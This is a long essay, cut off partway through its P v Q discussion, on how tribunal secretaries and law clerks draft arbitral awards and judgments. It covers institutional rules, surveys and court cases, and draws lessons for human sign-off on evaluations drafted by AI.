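# Hidden drafting by tribunal secretaries and law clerks, and what it predicts for human sign-off on AI-drafted evaluations

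## Who writes an award or a judgment

Arbitrators and judges are responsible for the decisions they sign, but many of them do not write every word. An arbitrator may have help from a tribunal secretary, a lawyer (often a junior one) who is not a member of the tribunal. A judge may have a law clerk, who researches the law, writes memoranda and often writes the first draft of an opinion. Much of this help is routine, but sometimes a losing party claims in court that the assistant was the real decision-maker. The court then has to work out what it means for one person to decide something that another person wrote up. The same question arises when a person approves a text that an AI system drafted.

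### From agreement to award

Arbitration is a private alternative to going to court. Two companies, or a company and a state, agree to put their dispute before one or more people of their own choosing and accept the result as binding. They usually agree to this in a clause of an ordinary contract, long before any dispute arises. The clause often names an institution to administer the case. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris is one of the best known, and its *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since June 1, 2026, give a fair picture of the steps in a case.

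The party with the complaint files a request, and the other side has 30 days to answer. A tribunal of one or three arbitrators is then chosen. If there are three, each side nominates one and the institution appoints the third as president, unless the parties have agreed on another method. All three must be independent of both sides. The tribunal meets the parties early to plan the case. The parties then submit written arguments and evidence, and the tribunal holds a hearing if either side wants one. Afterward, the arbitrators close the proceedings, deliberate in private and issue a written, binding decision called the award. A three-member tribunal decides by majority, or the president decides alone if there is no majority.

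Before signing an award, ICC arbitrators must send their draft to the ICC's supervisory body, the International Court of Arbitration, which despite its name does not resolve disputes itself. The Court can require changes to the award's form. On substance, it can only raise points, and the arbitrators are free to disagree. People other than the arbitrators therefore read and comment on every ICC award before it is signed, and the safeguard is that the tribunal has the final say on the result.

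An award normally contains an outcome (who pays whom, and how much) and the reasons for it. Under the 2020 rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA, 2020), the parties can agree to do without the reasons. The ICC's new fast-track procedure has the same option, according to *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* by Claudia Salomon, president of the ICC's court (Salomon, 2026). If an award can be valid without reasons, then deciding and explaining are separate jobs, and an arbitrator can at least in principle do the first and give someone else the second.

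### Why an award is hard to undo

A person who loses in court can usually appeal to a higher court, which reviews whether the judge got the law right. Parties to an arbitration give up most of this in advance. Under both the ICC and LCIA rules, they waive every form of recourse against the award as far as the law allows. Companies accept this because they want a final answer, and often because neither side trusts the other's home courts.

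The parties usually cannot sign away the right to ask a court to set the award aside, which means to annul it on one of a few legal grounds. Many countries have taken their list of grounds from the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template statute that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 1985. Under it, a court may annul an award if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if a party had no proper chance to present its case, if the arbitrators ruled on something outside the dispute they were given, or if the make-up of the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. A court may also annul an award if the law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if the award conflicts with public policy. The list does not allow a court to annul an award just because the arbitrators misread the contract or believed the wrong witness. Under England's own statute,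 the parties can similarly exclude an appeal on a point of law but not a complaint of serious irregularity.

Under the Model Law, a court cannot annul an award just because somebody else wrote it, or because the secretary reasoned badly, since errors of reasoning are not a ground for annulment. The losing party has to recast its grievance as an attack on the process, for example by arguing that the people who really decided were not the tribunal it had agreed to. It has every reason to try this because no other challenge is open to it, so the number of such challenges is a poor guide to how often secretaries overstep.

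### Secretaries and clerks

The law firm MoloLamken's *What is a tribunal secretary, and what do they do?* explains that tribunal secretaries are usually junior lawyers with some experience of arbitration, and that practicing lawyers who sit as arbitrators often pick a colleague. The arbitrator who supervises the secretary may therefore also be the secretary's boss outside the arbitration. This might make the arbitrator too ready to approve the secretary's work without checking it closely. It also gives the secretary a reason to write what the arbitrator seems to want, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a secretary who takes over from the arbitrator.

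The LCIA's guidance note for parties and arbitrators gives examples of a tribunal secretary's tasks, from organizing documents, proofreading and dealing with invoices to attending hearings and deliberations, summarizing the parties' submissions, reviewing legal authorities, and preparing first drafts of awards. Institutions differ over which of these tasks need the parties' consent, but both the ICC and the LCIA forbid a tribunal to delegate the decision itself. The International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA), a professional body, takes the view that secretaries to most tribunals now do much more than administration, and adds that some people find this controversial.

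How much a secretary drafts depends heavily on the arbitrator. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Problem of Padawan* (2021) describes some arbitrators who write the whole first draft themselves, others who write selected parts, and others who rely entirely on the secretary. It attributes the differences to character, working method and legal tradition. This account comes from inside the profession, and because tribunals deliberate in confidence, outsiders cannot easily count how many awards were first drafted entirely by the arbitrator or entirely by the secretary.

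The LCIA and the ICC have different rules on who pays the secretary. In an LCIA case, the secretary can charge by the hour, and the LCIA generally considers £100 to £250 reasonable. The LCIA pays this out of the deposits it has collected from the parties, and the hourly bills leave a record of how long the secretary worked. Under the ICC rules, the tribunal can claim back a secretary's reasonable expenses, but the appointment must not otherwise cost the parties anything, and the arbitrators may not make a separate arrangement with the parties about the secretary's fee. In effect, the arbitrators pay the secretary out of their own fees, which follow a scale tied to the amount in dispute. An ICC arbitrator who hands over work therefore gives up some money but saves some time.

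Law clerks do similar work in courts. In the United States, where clerkships are most developed, a federal clerk is typically a recent law graduate who works for one judge for a year or two on a public salary, though some clerks stay for a whole career. A clerk may read the filings before the judge does, write a memorandum on the case (a "bench memo"), discuss it with the judge, and draft the opinion that the judge will edit and issue. The litigants have no say in who the clerk is and do not learn what the clerk contributed to their case.

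Help with drafting causes more legal trouble in arbitration than in court for two reasons. The first is that litigants do not choose their judge, while parties to an arbitration choose their arbitrators for their judgment and expertise, or at least agree on how they will be chosen. The arbitration lawyer Lucy Winnington-Ingram, in *Challenges based on the misuse of tribunal secretaries*, calls the arbitrator's mandate "strictly personal" for this reason. The parties agreed to be bound by that individual, so that individual has to make the decision. The second reason is that a higher court may catch a legal mistake in a clerk's draft that the judge missed, but if an arbitrator misses a secretary's mistake, usually no one can correct it later.

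### The "fourth arbitrator"

Critics have a name for a secretary who in effect shares in the decision of a three-member tribunal: the fourth arbitrator. The phrase goes back to an article that Constantine Partasides, an arbitration lawyer, published in the journal *Arbitration International* in 2002 under the title "The Fourth Arbitrator? The Role of Secretaries to Tribunals in International Arbitration". (Partasides writes of "the term" almost as if colleagues were already using it, so the article may have fixed the phrase without inventing it.)

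Partasides put a question mark in the title. The law firm Reed Smith's *The ‘fourth arbitrator’* (2021) reproduces a passage explaining that the term referred to a worry about secretaries deciding cases, "rather than to a state of affairs that is presently believed to exist". Partasides argued that this worry could damage the legitimacy of arbitration whether or not it was justified. The article also warned, more pointedly, that an arbitrator who gives up the writing also gives up a check on the reasoning. A second article in 2012 took a softer line, as the extracts in Dedezade's *Be nice to the kid in the corner* show.

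The complaint is older than the term "fourth arbitrator." In 1990 the Paris Court of Appeal heard Compagnie Honeywell Bull's attempt to set aside an ICC award in its dispute with Computacion Bull de Venezuela. Honeywell argued in part that the tribunal's secretary had "interfered" during a two-day hearing. According to Reed Smith, the court rejected this argument because the tribunal was entitled to appoint a secretary and Honeywell had not explained how any interference would have hurt it more than its opponent. The second reason concerns only even-handedness, so the ruling leaves open what a court should do about a secretary who takes over the whole decision but favors neither side.

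### Four questions about one decision

People arguing about hidden help tend to confuse four questions: who wrote the text, who influenced the result, who decided, and who was told about the help. An invented case shows how much the answers can differ.

A builder finishes a refrigerated warehouse seven months late, and the buyer refuses to pay the last €9 million. Three arbitrators hear the dispute. The president, Adler, tells the parties that Brandt, a junior lawyer at Adler's firm, will look after the files and book the rooms. After the hearing, the arbitrators agree that the buyer owes the money, minus a deduction for the delay. Adler has about €1 million in mind but is unsure of the method, and asks Chen, another lawyer at the firm, for a note on how to value lost time. The method in Chen's note gives a deduction of €3 million, and Adler finds it persuasive. At the next meeting, Adler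 presents the method without mentioning Chen. The other two arbitrators check it against the expert evidence. One accepts it, and the other argues against it and is outvoted. Brandt then writes the entire ninety-page award, with the co-arbitrators' knowledge, and the tribunal corrects and signs it.

Brandt wrote the award. Chen was the outside influence on the amount but wrote none of the award and is named nowhere. Adler and the arbitrator who voted for the method made the decision, because they weighed the method against the evidence and could have rejected it. The parties heard only that Brandt would handle files and rooms. The co-arbitrators also knew that Brandt was drafting, but only Adler knew about Chen.

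Small changes to the story can change one answer without changing the others. If Adler had written to everyone about Chen's note, the influence would have been the same, but it would not have been hidden. Or suppose the arbitrators had agreed on nothing beforehand and had signed Brandt's ninety pages, including the €3 million figure, after glancing at the last page. The award could be word for word the same, yet it would be hard to say that the arbitrators had decided the amount. A reader could not tell from the finished text whether they had, and proof that Brandt wrote it would not help, because Brandt wrote it in both versions.

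The difference is whether the signatories, the people who approve the text and answer for it, exercised independent judgment. They did if they reached their conclusion by weighing the material and could have reached a different one from the draft's. Influence alone does not rule this out, since hearings exist so that advocates and expert witnesses can openly influence arbitrators.

An outsider can learn something from a signature only if the signatory could have withheld it. In arbitration under the LCIA rules, an arbitrator can refuse to sign, and the majority's signatures are then enough if the award states why one is missing. People now also sign evaluations of papers, people, products and AI systems that an AI model mostly wrote. Readers who rely on such an evaluation assume that the person who approved it weighed the evidence and would have sent the draft back if it had been wrong. If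 the approver had no time to look at the evidence, or no authority to reject the draft, readers can hold that person responsible, but they don't have a second judgment to rely on.

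## What an arbitrator may hand to an assistant

Arbitration lawyers agree that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision, but they disagree about which tasks are part of deciding. Some would let a secretary handle only logistics, while others would let the secretary write the whole first draft of the award.

### What counts as delegation

An arbitrator delegates a decision when the award rests on someone else's assessment of the dispute and the arbitrator has neither assessed the dispute personally nor properly tested that assessment. Having someone else do preparatory work is not delegation, as long as the arbitrator still makes the decision afterward. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Highlights from CanArb Week 2023* (2023) quotes an English judge in the 2017 case of P v Q, who said that each arbitrator must apply "personal and independent judgment", consider both sides' arguments, and use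 reasonable diligence. In 2015, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court similarly required arbitrators to know the file, deliberate, and take part in the decision, according to Global Arbitration News' *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Decision* (2015).

Both accounts concern what the arbitrator does, so neither gives a clear list of jobs for the secretary. The Padawan post on Kluwer Arbitration Blog points out that a secretary can write even the order to pay without deciding anything, if the arbitrator has already explained what the tribunal agreed. But a secretary who writes none of the award may still have too much power over it. If an arbitrator knows the witness evidence only from a secretary's summary, the secretary has chosen which evidence counts, and the arbitrator does not know the file.

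Gaps in the tribunal's instructions are harder to classify. Suppose Brandt, the junior lawyer who wrote the award in the warehouse case, notices while drafting that the arbitrators never discussed the builder's argument that the buyer caused two of the seven months' delay by approving some drawings late. The award has to address this argument, so Brandt picks an answer and writes three paragraphs to support it. The arbitrators have decided the point if they notice the paragraphs and think it through. But if they read past them, Brandt has decided it, even though nobody asked Brandt to and the arbitrators may sincerely believe that every conclusion in the award is their own.

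### The main positions

Ashurst's *Tribunal Secretaries* (2017) divides a secretary's possible tasks into administrative and substantive ones. Few people object to a secretary contacting the parties, arranging hearings and keeping the evidence in order. People disagree about whether a secretary should do legal research, review evidence, prepare chronologies, attend the tribunal's deliberations, or draft even the routine parts of an award.

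The strictest view is that secretaries should do only administrative work. Russia argued this when it tried to overturn the awards against it in the Yukos case (Global Arbitration News, *A Discussion of the Yukos Case*). The best reason for this view is that a secretary can influence a decision long before anyone drafts an award. *Research based report on the use of tribunal secretaries* (2015), by the London law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner (BLP), raises the question of whether partiality might affect a research note or a summary of the evidence. An arbitrator who reads a four-page summary of twelve witness statements may never learn what the secretary left out.

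The practical objection is that arbitrators in large cases need more help than this. Berk Hasan Özdem, then a law student at Galatasaray University in Istanbul, describes the problem in *Entrusting the Secretary to the Tribunal*. The parties in a big arbitration have teams of lawyers producing documents, and the tribunal has one or three people to read them. Global Arbitration News even suggests that a tribunal might as well not appoint a secretary who can only do administration. This seems overstated, since somebody has to organize the hearings, but it explains why the strict rule has been hard to follow.

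The ICC's 2012 note on secretaries came close to the strict view. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Miss Moneypenny vs the Fourth Musketeer* (2013), the note stressed administrative duties, discouraged more substantive work, and required the tribunal to personally draft "any decision". The note was less strict about legal research and attending deliberations, both of which BLP reports were on its list of acceptable duties.

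A second group accepts some drafting by secretaries, but not of the parts of an award that deal with the merits. Michael Polkinghorne and Charles Rosenberg proposed this as a uniform standard in 2014. *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries* (Puertas and Álvarez) summarizes their proposal. Secretaries could not make decisions or draft substantive portions of awards, but they could draft procedural orders and the non-substantive portions if the tribunal gave them detailed guidance beforehand and scrutinized the draft afterward. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2014) argues for a common standard on grounds of legitimacy. Institutions had different rules or none, so a losing party could always wonder whether the secretary had gone too far.

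The Swiss arbitrator and scholar Pierre Lalive was known as a champion of secretaries, but he gave a deeper reason against handing over the writing. In a passage that Özdem translates, he argues that an award's "content and expressions are inseparable and interdependent". Arbitrators become reasonably sure that a decision is right only as they choose the words for it. An arbitrator who gives a secretary the result and asks for reasons to match may therefore never discover that the reasons don't work. Partasides had given a similar warning.

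Lalive's argument is persuasive about the value of writing, but writing the draft is a poor test of who decided. When three arbitrators hear a case, often one writes the draft and the other two comment on it. Those two also miss the discipline of finding the words, yet nobody concludes that they failed to decide. Lalive identifies a check on the reasoning that is lost when someone else writes. An arbitrator can partly restore it by rewriting the draft or working through its reasoning step by step, but probably not by correcting the spelling and a few dates.

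It is also hard to say which parts of an award are substantive. A summary of the expert evidence may settle who wins if it leaves out one expert's main concession, even though it looks like background. The Spanish Arbitration Club's 2019 code of practice draws the line differently. Puertas and Álvarez report that the code bars tribunals from delegating the "evaluative role concerning the positions of the parties in fact or in law". This rule covers an evaluation wherever it appears, including in an internal memorandum the parties will never see.

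The most permissive of the main positions lets a secretary draft any part of an award under the arbitrators' direction and review. Its best-known statement is the 2014 *Guide on Arbitral Secretaries* from Young ICCA, ICCA's branch for younger practitioners. The *Guide* tells each arbitrator not to delegate "any part of his or her personal mandate" and lists tasks a secretary may do. The main ones, according to Global Arbitration News, are researching law and discrete questions of fact, reviewing the parties' submissions and evidence, attending deliberations, and drafting "appropriate parts" of the award. Puertas and Álvarez note that the *Guide* does not generally separate substantive from non-substantive parts.

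Several courts have taken a similar view. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court accepts that a secretary may help draft an award under the tribunal's instruction and supervision. Belgium's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, went further in a case involving the Turkish contractor Emek. According to a summary by the Canadian law firm Singleton Reynolds, it held that a secretary may draft the award if the tribunal reviews the file and then reviews, corrects and validates the text. Reviewing the file is important because without it an arbitrator can check a draft for consistency but can't tell whether it is true to the evidence. In the Yukos case, the Hague Court of Appeal held that tribunals may choose how much drafting to give a secretary if the parties have not agreed otherwise. It relied partly on a treatise by Gary Born, a leading writer on arbitration.

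Supporters of this approach also point to cost. Özdem notes that an arbitrator whose fee depends on the amount in dispute has little reason to spend weeks writing every word, and that parties paying by the hour have little reason to want this. This is a good argument for using secretaries, but also a reason to doubt that busy arbitrators will always review the drafts as carefully as the courts assume.

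*Aligning Arbitrator Assistance with the Parties' Legitimate Expectations* (Jensen, 2020) starts from the parties instead of the tasks. It proposes that arbitrators discuss the secretary's role with the parties and agree on it in writing. If they haven't, the parties' legitimate expectations determine what the secretary may do. This suits a process that depends on consent, but once a dispute about the secretary has begun, the two sides will usually remember expecting different things.

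### What practitioners accept

Surveys suggest that practitioners approve of secretaries but are much less willing to let them draft awards. Ozdem (2019), in *Qui est le secrétaire du tribunal arbitral?*, reports that 95% of respondents to a survey at ICCA's 2012 congress in Singapore approved of using secretaries. But Global Arbitration News reports that 67% of respondents to a Young ICCA survey rejected the idea that a secretary should prepare the first draft of an award. By comparison, Young ICCA's *Guide*, which MoloLamken describes as largely based on two such surveys, is fairly generous in allowing secretaries to draft "appropriate parts".

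BLP asked respondents which of fifteen tasks a tribunal may appropriately give a secretary. Nearly everyone accepted organizing hearings (98%) and files (95%). Views on the more contentious tasks were as follows.

| Task | Respondents who called it appropriate |
|---|---|
| Prepare a note of the procedural history for the award | 74% |
| Attend the tribunal's deliberations | 58% |
| Draft procedural orders | 51% |
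| Conduct legal research | 47% |
| Write non-substantive parts of the award | 40% |
| Summarize fact or expert evidence for the award | 33% |
| Review evidence | 24% |
| Write a legal analysis of the parties' arguments for the award | 14% |
| Participate in the tribunal's deliberations | 10% |
| Write substantive parts of the award | 10% |

Only 58 people responded, so the last two figures represent about six people each, and many respondents came from firms in BLP's own network. The answers also depended on the wording. A procedural history is a standard example of a non-substantive part of an award, yet 74% would let a secretary prepare one and only 40% would let a secretary write "non-substantive parts". But the steep drop toward the bottom of the table is hard to explain by wording alone. Most respondents would let a secretary listen to the arbitrators deliberate, but very few would let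 the secretary join in or write up the merits.

Reported practice is similar. In 2012, Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case surveyed arbitration practitioners (Queen Mary 2013). Tribunals appointed secretaries in 35% of cases. Only 10% of arbitrators reported that a secretary had drafted substantive parts of an award, and 4% that a secretary had discussed the merits with them. Practice differed by region and legal tradition. Ozdem cites survey figures showing that secretaries were used in 62% of Latin American arbitrations and 23% of North American ones.

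The 10% and 4% figures are probably too low, because they come from arbitrators describing their own conduct at a time when the ICC was telling tribunals to write their own decisions. The New York City Bar Association's *Secretaries to International Arbitral Tribunals* (2008), which drew on inquiries to institutions, arbitrators and counsel, found that secretaries "not uncommonly" had a more substantive role, sometimes including drafting awards. Practitioners also seem wary of drafting help from AI. In a White & Case survey (2025), 23% thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to draft their reasoning.

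### Total Support: a draft revealed by the bill

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, the country's highest court for non-constitutional matters, examined an assistant's work in unusual detail in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002). The dispute arose from the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business. The sellers claimed about R4.1 million in interest and a further R20 million of the price, and the buyer counterclaimed for R11.7 million that it said it had overpaid. The arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, heard the case in September 1999 and dismissed all the claims on October 21.

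The sellers applied to set the award aside, at first arguing only that Reynolds had made errors so gross that they pointed to misconduct. Their attorney then received schedules of the hours and fees of Reynolds and his assistant, Dario Milo. The sellers concluded from these that Milo had written the award and that its findings were his, so they added a complaint that Reynolds had abdicated his duties.

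The parties had known about Milo all along. They agreed before the hearing that Reynolds would have an assistant, originally to be paid out of Reynolds's own fee. In May 1999 Reynolds wrote that the case looked complex and that he now thought the assistant should be charged for separately. The parties agreed, and later raised the assistant's pay to a flat R300 an hour. They never agreed on exactly what he would do. The sellers said they had expected him to do research and the sort of work a South African judge's registrar does, such as attending court and secretarial tasks.

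Milo in fact did seven things, none of which was in dispute by the time of the appeal:

1. He helped arrange the pre-arbitration meeting.
2. He took part in correspondence and discussions with the parties' attorneys.
3. He took detailed notes during the hearing.
4. He discussed the merits of the case with Reynolds.
5. He did research.
6. He prepared the first draft of the award.
7. He made changes to that draft.

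The court accepted that an arbitrator may use an assistant, but said the arbitrator should get the parties to agree on exactly what the assistant will do. Without an agreement, the assistant should not do anything that encroaches on an arbitrator's normal work. An assistant may never take over the decision. The test in each case was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

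The court found that the sellers should have expected Milo to do more than secretarial work, given the letter about complexity and the size of his fees. To do useful research, Milo needed to understand the issues and discuss them with Reynolds, and the court thought it reasonable for this to lead to a draft. This was fairly generous to Reynolds. The court had just said that arbitrators should obtain a clear agreement, but it then inferred permission for a draft award from an hourly rate and a remark about complexity.

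The evidence on whether Reynolds had made the decision himself came from his own affidavit. He said that he discussed the case with Milo throughout and told him his views on each issue and on the result. After the hearing, while Reynolds was away in Cape Town, Milo offered to prepare a rough draft, and Reynolds agreed on the basis that it would follow those views. Reynolds disagreed with some of the draft and wanted a different structure. He said he spent 15 hours considering the draft, rewriting it and discussing it with Milo. His fee schedule listed some of this time as proofreading, but he said it had been substantial redrafting.

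The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa accepted this account because the sellers had put forward no facts against it. South African courts decide such applications mainly on written affidavits, and they generally accept the respondent's version when the facts are in dispute. Someone had suggested in the lower court that oral evidence be heard, which would have let lawyers question Reynolds, but nobody pressed the point. The appeal court therefore found that the award was the product of Reynolds's "own, independent view". It saw nothing to suggest that Milo had influenced him, "consciously or unconsciously", so much that Milo's view became his.

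According to Reynolds, he had settled on a result before Milo started to write, and he changed the draft when he disagreed with it. If that is right, this was not delegation. However, the only support for his account outside his own word was the fee schedule, which could show how long he had worked on the draft but not how much he had changed. A comparison of Milo's draft with the signed award could have shown that, but the judgment does not mention one. Reynolds also could hardly have testified about unconscious influence, since he would not have noticed it.

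The award also contained a serious mistake. The buyer owed one installment of the price if any one of three conditions, including an earnings target, had been met. Reynolds wrote that neither side relied on the target, but the sellers' written argument, which was read out to him, had said that the buyer failed to prove the target was missed. Without the mistake, he would presumably have refused to let the buyer set the installment off against R1.8 million in interest that it admitted owing. The court called the error "a cardinal one" but found it an honest mistake and not a gross one, so the award stood. It treated the error and Milo's draft as separate complaints and never considered which of the two men first wrote the sentence. If Milo did, an experienced attorney missed the error in a 15-hour review, but Reynolds may have introduced it himself.

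The sellers also had to pay Reynolds's costs of the appeal hearing on a punitive scale, because they had kept up what the court saw as a baseless attack on his integrity. That gives other parties a reason to hesitate before going to court over a surprising entry in an arbitrator's bill.

Milo was completing his legal training under Reynolds in 1999. He later became a partner at Webber Wentzel, a Johannesburg law firm, and described the case in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026). He recalls writing a first draft based on Reynolds's views and directions, and says that Reynolds then restructured it and made substantive edits. His account agrees with the affidavit on every main point. However, Milo is not a neutral witness, because he worked for Reynolds, the accusation concerned him too, and he had long known what the court found.

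Milo writes that the court held that the parties had agreed he would do substantive work. That is firmer than the judgment, which records that they reached no agreement on the precise scope of his work and that the court inferred their consent from the circumstances. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the case as a precedent, because the court settled the details of a vague arrangement after the event, and another court could have settled them differently.

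### Arbitrators who were not lawyers

Reynolds could at least have written the award without Milo. Some arbitrators can't write one alone, because parties in technical disputes may choose an engineer or architect who knows the subject but has no legal training. If a lawyer helps such an arbitrator with the award, it is less clear that the arbitrator can review the lawyer's work.

Frick, Hahn and colleagues describe the dispute behind Swiss ruling 4A_709/2014 of May 21, 2015, in *Arbitration Yearbook Switzerland*. A Luxembourg company hired a Swiss contractor to refurbish a building for CHF 5 million. Their contract named the project's architect as sole arbitrator and required him to decide by what was fair instead of by strict law. After the company terminated the contract, the architect ordered the contractor to pay CHF 2.5 million. The contractor complained that there had really been two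 arbitrators, the architect and a Geneva lawyer, with a second lawyer as secretary. It alleged that the Geneva lawyer had run the whole hearing.

The architect had anticipated this complaint in the award. In the text, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog reproduces, he says that he hired the two lawyers at his own expense because of the contractor's "openly hostile attitude". They kept the minutes, advised him on the contractor's many procedural objections, and helped him draft the award. He also says that he alone was responsible for the outcome, "without influence or advice". He presumably meant advice about who should win, since he says in the same passage that the lawyers advised him on procedure.

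The court upheld the award. It confirmed that an arbitrator's task is personal and can't be delegated, even to a colleague in the same firm. But arbitrators may get help from a secretary or an outside consultant unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and an arbitrator without legal training may consult a legal specialist. The helper must work under the arbitrator's instruction and supervision and have no power to decide. According to Frick and colleagues, the court found no evidence that the lawyer had conducted the hearing or that the architect had not decided alone.

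The Padawan post on Kluwer Arbitration Blog criticizes the arrangement because the parties had no chance to comment on the consultant's opinions, and argues that the consultant should have had to meet the same standards of independence as an arbitrator. These are reasonable complaints about fairness, but they don't show that the architect failed to decide the dispute himself. He knew the building trade, and the contract required him to decide according to what was fair, so he could form his own view without understanding every procedural objection.

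Quimbee's *Sacheri (Italy) v. Robotto (Italy)*, a case summary for law students, describes a 1989 Italian case about a construction contract that called for formal arbitration. Italian law required the arbitrators in a formal arbitration to decide according to law. These arbitrators had no legal training, so they appointed a lawyer to act as their expert and write the award, which went in Robotto's favor. Sacheri asked the Court of Appeal in Genoa to annul it, arguing that the arbitrators understood the technical side of construction but knew too little law to understand or review the lawyer's award. The court upheld the award, and Sacheri took the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

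Writers on arbitration cite Sacheri as a rare case in which an award was set aside because the arbitrators had handed over the decision. Like the Swiss architect, the Italian arbitrators used a lawyer to make up for what they did not know. But their task was to apply the law, and if Sacheri was right, they could not tell whether the lawyer had applied it correctly. Reading the award several times would not have given them a reason to accept or reject it. Courts that allow a secretary to draft under supervision assume that the arbitrator is competent to supervise, as a senior lawyer reviewing a junior's work normally is.

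### What the institutions allow

The major institutions handle drafting differently, and the LCIA has changed the most. In 2015 its guidance still limited secretaries to tasks such as organizing papers, highlighting relevant authorities and keeping chronologies and time sheets, according to BLP. HFW's *Tribunal Secretaries* (2017) describes the main features of new guidance issued that year, which let parties object to the person the tribunal proposed, required secretaries to sign a statement of independence and set out a clear procedure for removing them. The LCIA's rules now require the parties' express consent to a secretary's tasks, which can include writing first drafts of awards under the tribunal's supervision.

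The ICC's guidance allows secretaries to prepare notes and memoranda. In the Emek case, which arose from an ICC arbitration, the applicants complained that the secretary had drafted parts of an award that went beyond the facts. Winnington-Ingram explains that the Belgian court considered its permissive ruling consistent with the ICC's guidance because notes and memoranda could conceivably end up in the final award. This reading is hard to reconcile with the ICC's earlier instruction that tribunals draft every decision personally. If a tribunal can paste a secretary's memorandum into its award, a ban on secretaries drafting awards does little to stop them from writing the same text as a memorandum.

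The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre (HKIAC) has stricter written rules. Its guidelines, which took effect in June 2014, use the distinction Polkinghorne and Rosenberg favored and allow secretaries to draft only the non-substantive parts of an award. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) focuses on the secretary's appointment, which according to Winnington-Ingram needs the parties' agreement. CEPANI, the Belgian arbitration center, bars secretaries from deliberations and from drafting awards, which is considerably stricter than the Belgian court's ruling on ICC practice.

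Some of these differences may narrow in practice, because the same people work under several sets of rules. 39 Essex Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, offers its junior members as secretaries. Its web page *Tribunal Secretaries* mentions experience with the rules of the ICC, LCIA and SIAC, among others. If the parties approve, the juniors will summarize submissions, review authorities and prepare first drafts of sections of awards.

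The choice of institution can still matter if the losing party goes to court. The Hague Court of Appeal left the amount of drafting to the tribunal only because the parties had made no specific agreement about it. Parties who adopt a set of rules agree to follow them, so breaking them can be a ground for annulment. If a secretary drafts the merits section of an award, the loser may therefore have an argument for annulment in an HKIAC case where the tribunal had promised to follow the guidelines, but not in an LCIA case where the parties had consented to the drafting, even if the arbitrators read, corrected and thought about the draft equally carefully in both.

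## Help that parties and fellow arbitrators do not know about

Parties can enforce limits on a secretary's work only if they find out what the secretary did. Assistance with a decision is hidden if its existence or extent is unknown to the people the decision affects or to someone who signs the decision. In the warehouse case, Brandt's drafting was hidden only from the parties, but Chen's note was also hidden from two of the arbitrators.

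Parties who don't know about the help can't object to it or ask how the arbitrators checked it. Someone who signs a draft without knowing about the help may trust it for the wrong reason, for example because it seems to come from an experienced colleague. A judge may make the same mistake when signing an order without knowing that a staff member used AI to write it.

People often know that an assistant is involved but not how much the assistant does. The parties in Total Support had agreed to an assistant without settling his exact tasks, and Russia complained in the Yukos case that nobody had told it how large an assistant's role had become. A party made the same complaint in P v Q, an English case that led to two High Court rulings in 2017. That case also raised the question of what happens when fellow arbitrators don't know how much an assistant does.

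### An email to the wrong person

*P v Q and Ors* began as an LCIA arbitration over a joint venture. The court withheld everyone's names, and P is the party that complained. The tribunal consisted of a chairman and one arbitrator appointed by each side. With the parties' agreement, the chairman appointed a secretary, a lawyer who also worked as his legal adviser. According to the judge, Popplewell (2017), the parties set no limits on what the secretary could do.

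In March 2016, a paralegal at P's law firm emailed the tribunal a letter about P's compliance with an order to produce documents. The chairman meant to forward it to the secretary but sent his message to the paralegal instead. He wrote, "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?"

P's lawyers asked for a detailed description of everything the tribunal had delegated to the secretary, and for the tribunal's internal communications. The chairman replied that nobody had "delegated" any function. He said the secretary had organized papers, highlighted legal authorities, kept chronologies and prepared draft orders for the tribunal to consider. He refused to hand over any documents.

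P then asked the LCIA to remove all three arbitrators. A panel of three experienced arbitrators rejected the complaints about the secretary but removed the chairman over comments he had made at a conference. P then asked the High Court to remove the two remaining arbitrators, arguing that they had failed to conduct the proceedings properly.

The chairman said he had sent the email to get an update on which document issues were still outstanding. Popplewell saw no reason to doubt this, though "Your reaction" is an odd way to ask for an update. The judge added that even if the chairman had wanted the secretary's opinion on the merits, it did not follow that the chairman had given up making the decision himself.

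### What the hours showed

P's other evidence was the time records for three procedural decisions. The tribunal had dealt with sharing documents with a second arbitration involving P, refused to pause the case until that arbitration had been heard, and ordered P's lawyers to certify what they had done to obtain certain documents.

| Decision | Secretary | Chairman | Co-arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
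| Sharing documents | 9 hours | 8.6 hours | 3 and 1.5 hours |
| Refusing to pause the case | 14 hours | 10 hours | 2 and 4.75 hours |
| Producing documents | 33 hours | 45 hours | 10 and 13.5 hours |

P argued that the secretary had worked so many more hours than the co-arbitrators that they must have handed him their work. Popplewell looked at how much work each decision needed. The first was six pages long and mostly recorded what the parties had agreed. The second contained about three pages of analysis and revisited a question the tribunal had decided before. The third was 64 pages long, but most of them summarized the parties' arguments, and the tribunal applied the same reasoning to many categories of documents. He concluded that the co-arbitrators had spent enough time on all three. If the chairman had too, the secretary's hours were weak evidence that the tribunal had handed him its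 work.

This is a sensible way to read time records. A secretary who spends 33 hours summarizing submissions may have less influence than one who spends 20 minutes suggesting who should win. The records are also some evidence against rubber-stamping, since an arbitrator who spends ten hours on an order has probably read it before signing. But they can't show whether an arbitrator formed a view before reading the draft or got that view from it. The co-arbitrators said they had formed preliminary views first, and P had no document to check this against.

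### Process and function

Popplewell reviewed guidance from the LCIA, Young ICCA and others, and found that practitioners disagreed about what secretaries should do. His own test requires each arbitrator to apply personal and independent judgment, and does not depend on a list of tasks. A tribunal may not use a secretary in a way that leads any arbitrator to give up or impair that judgment, and how much work the arbitrator must do to exercise it depends on the decision.

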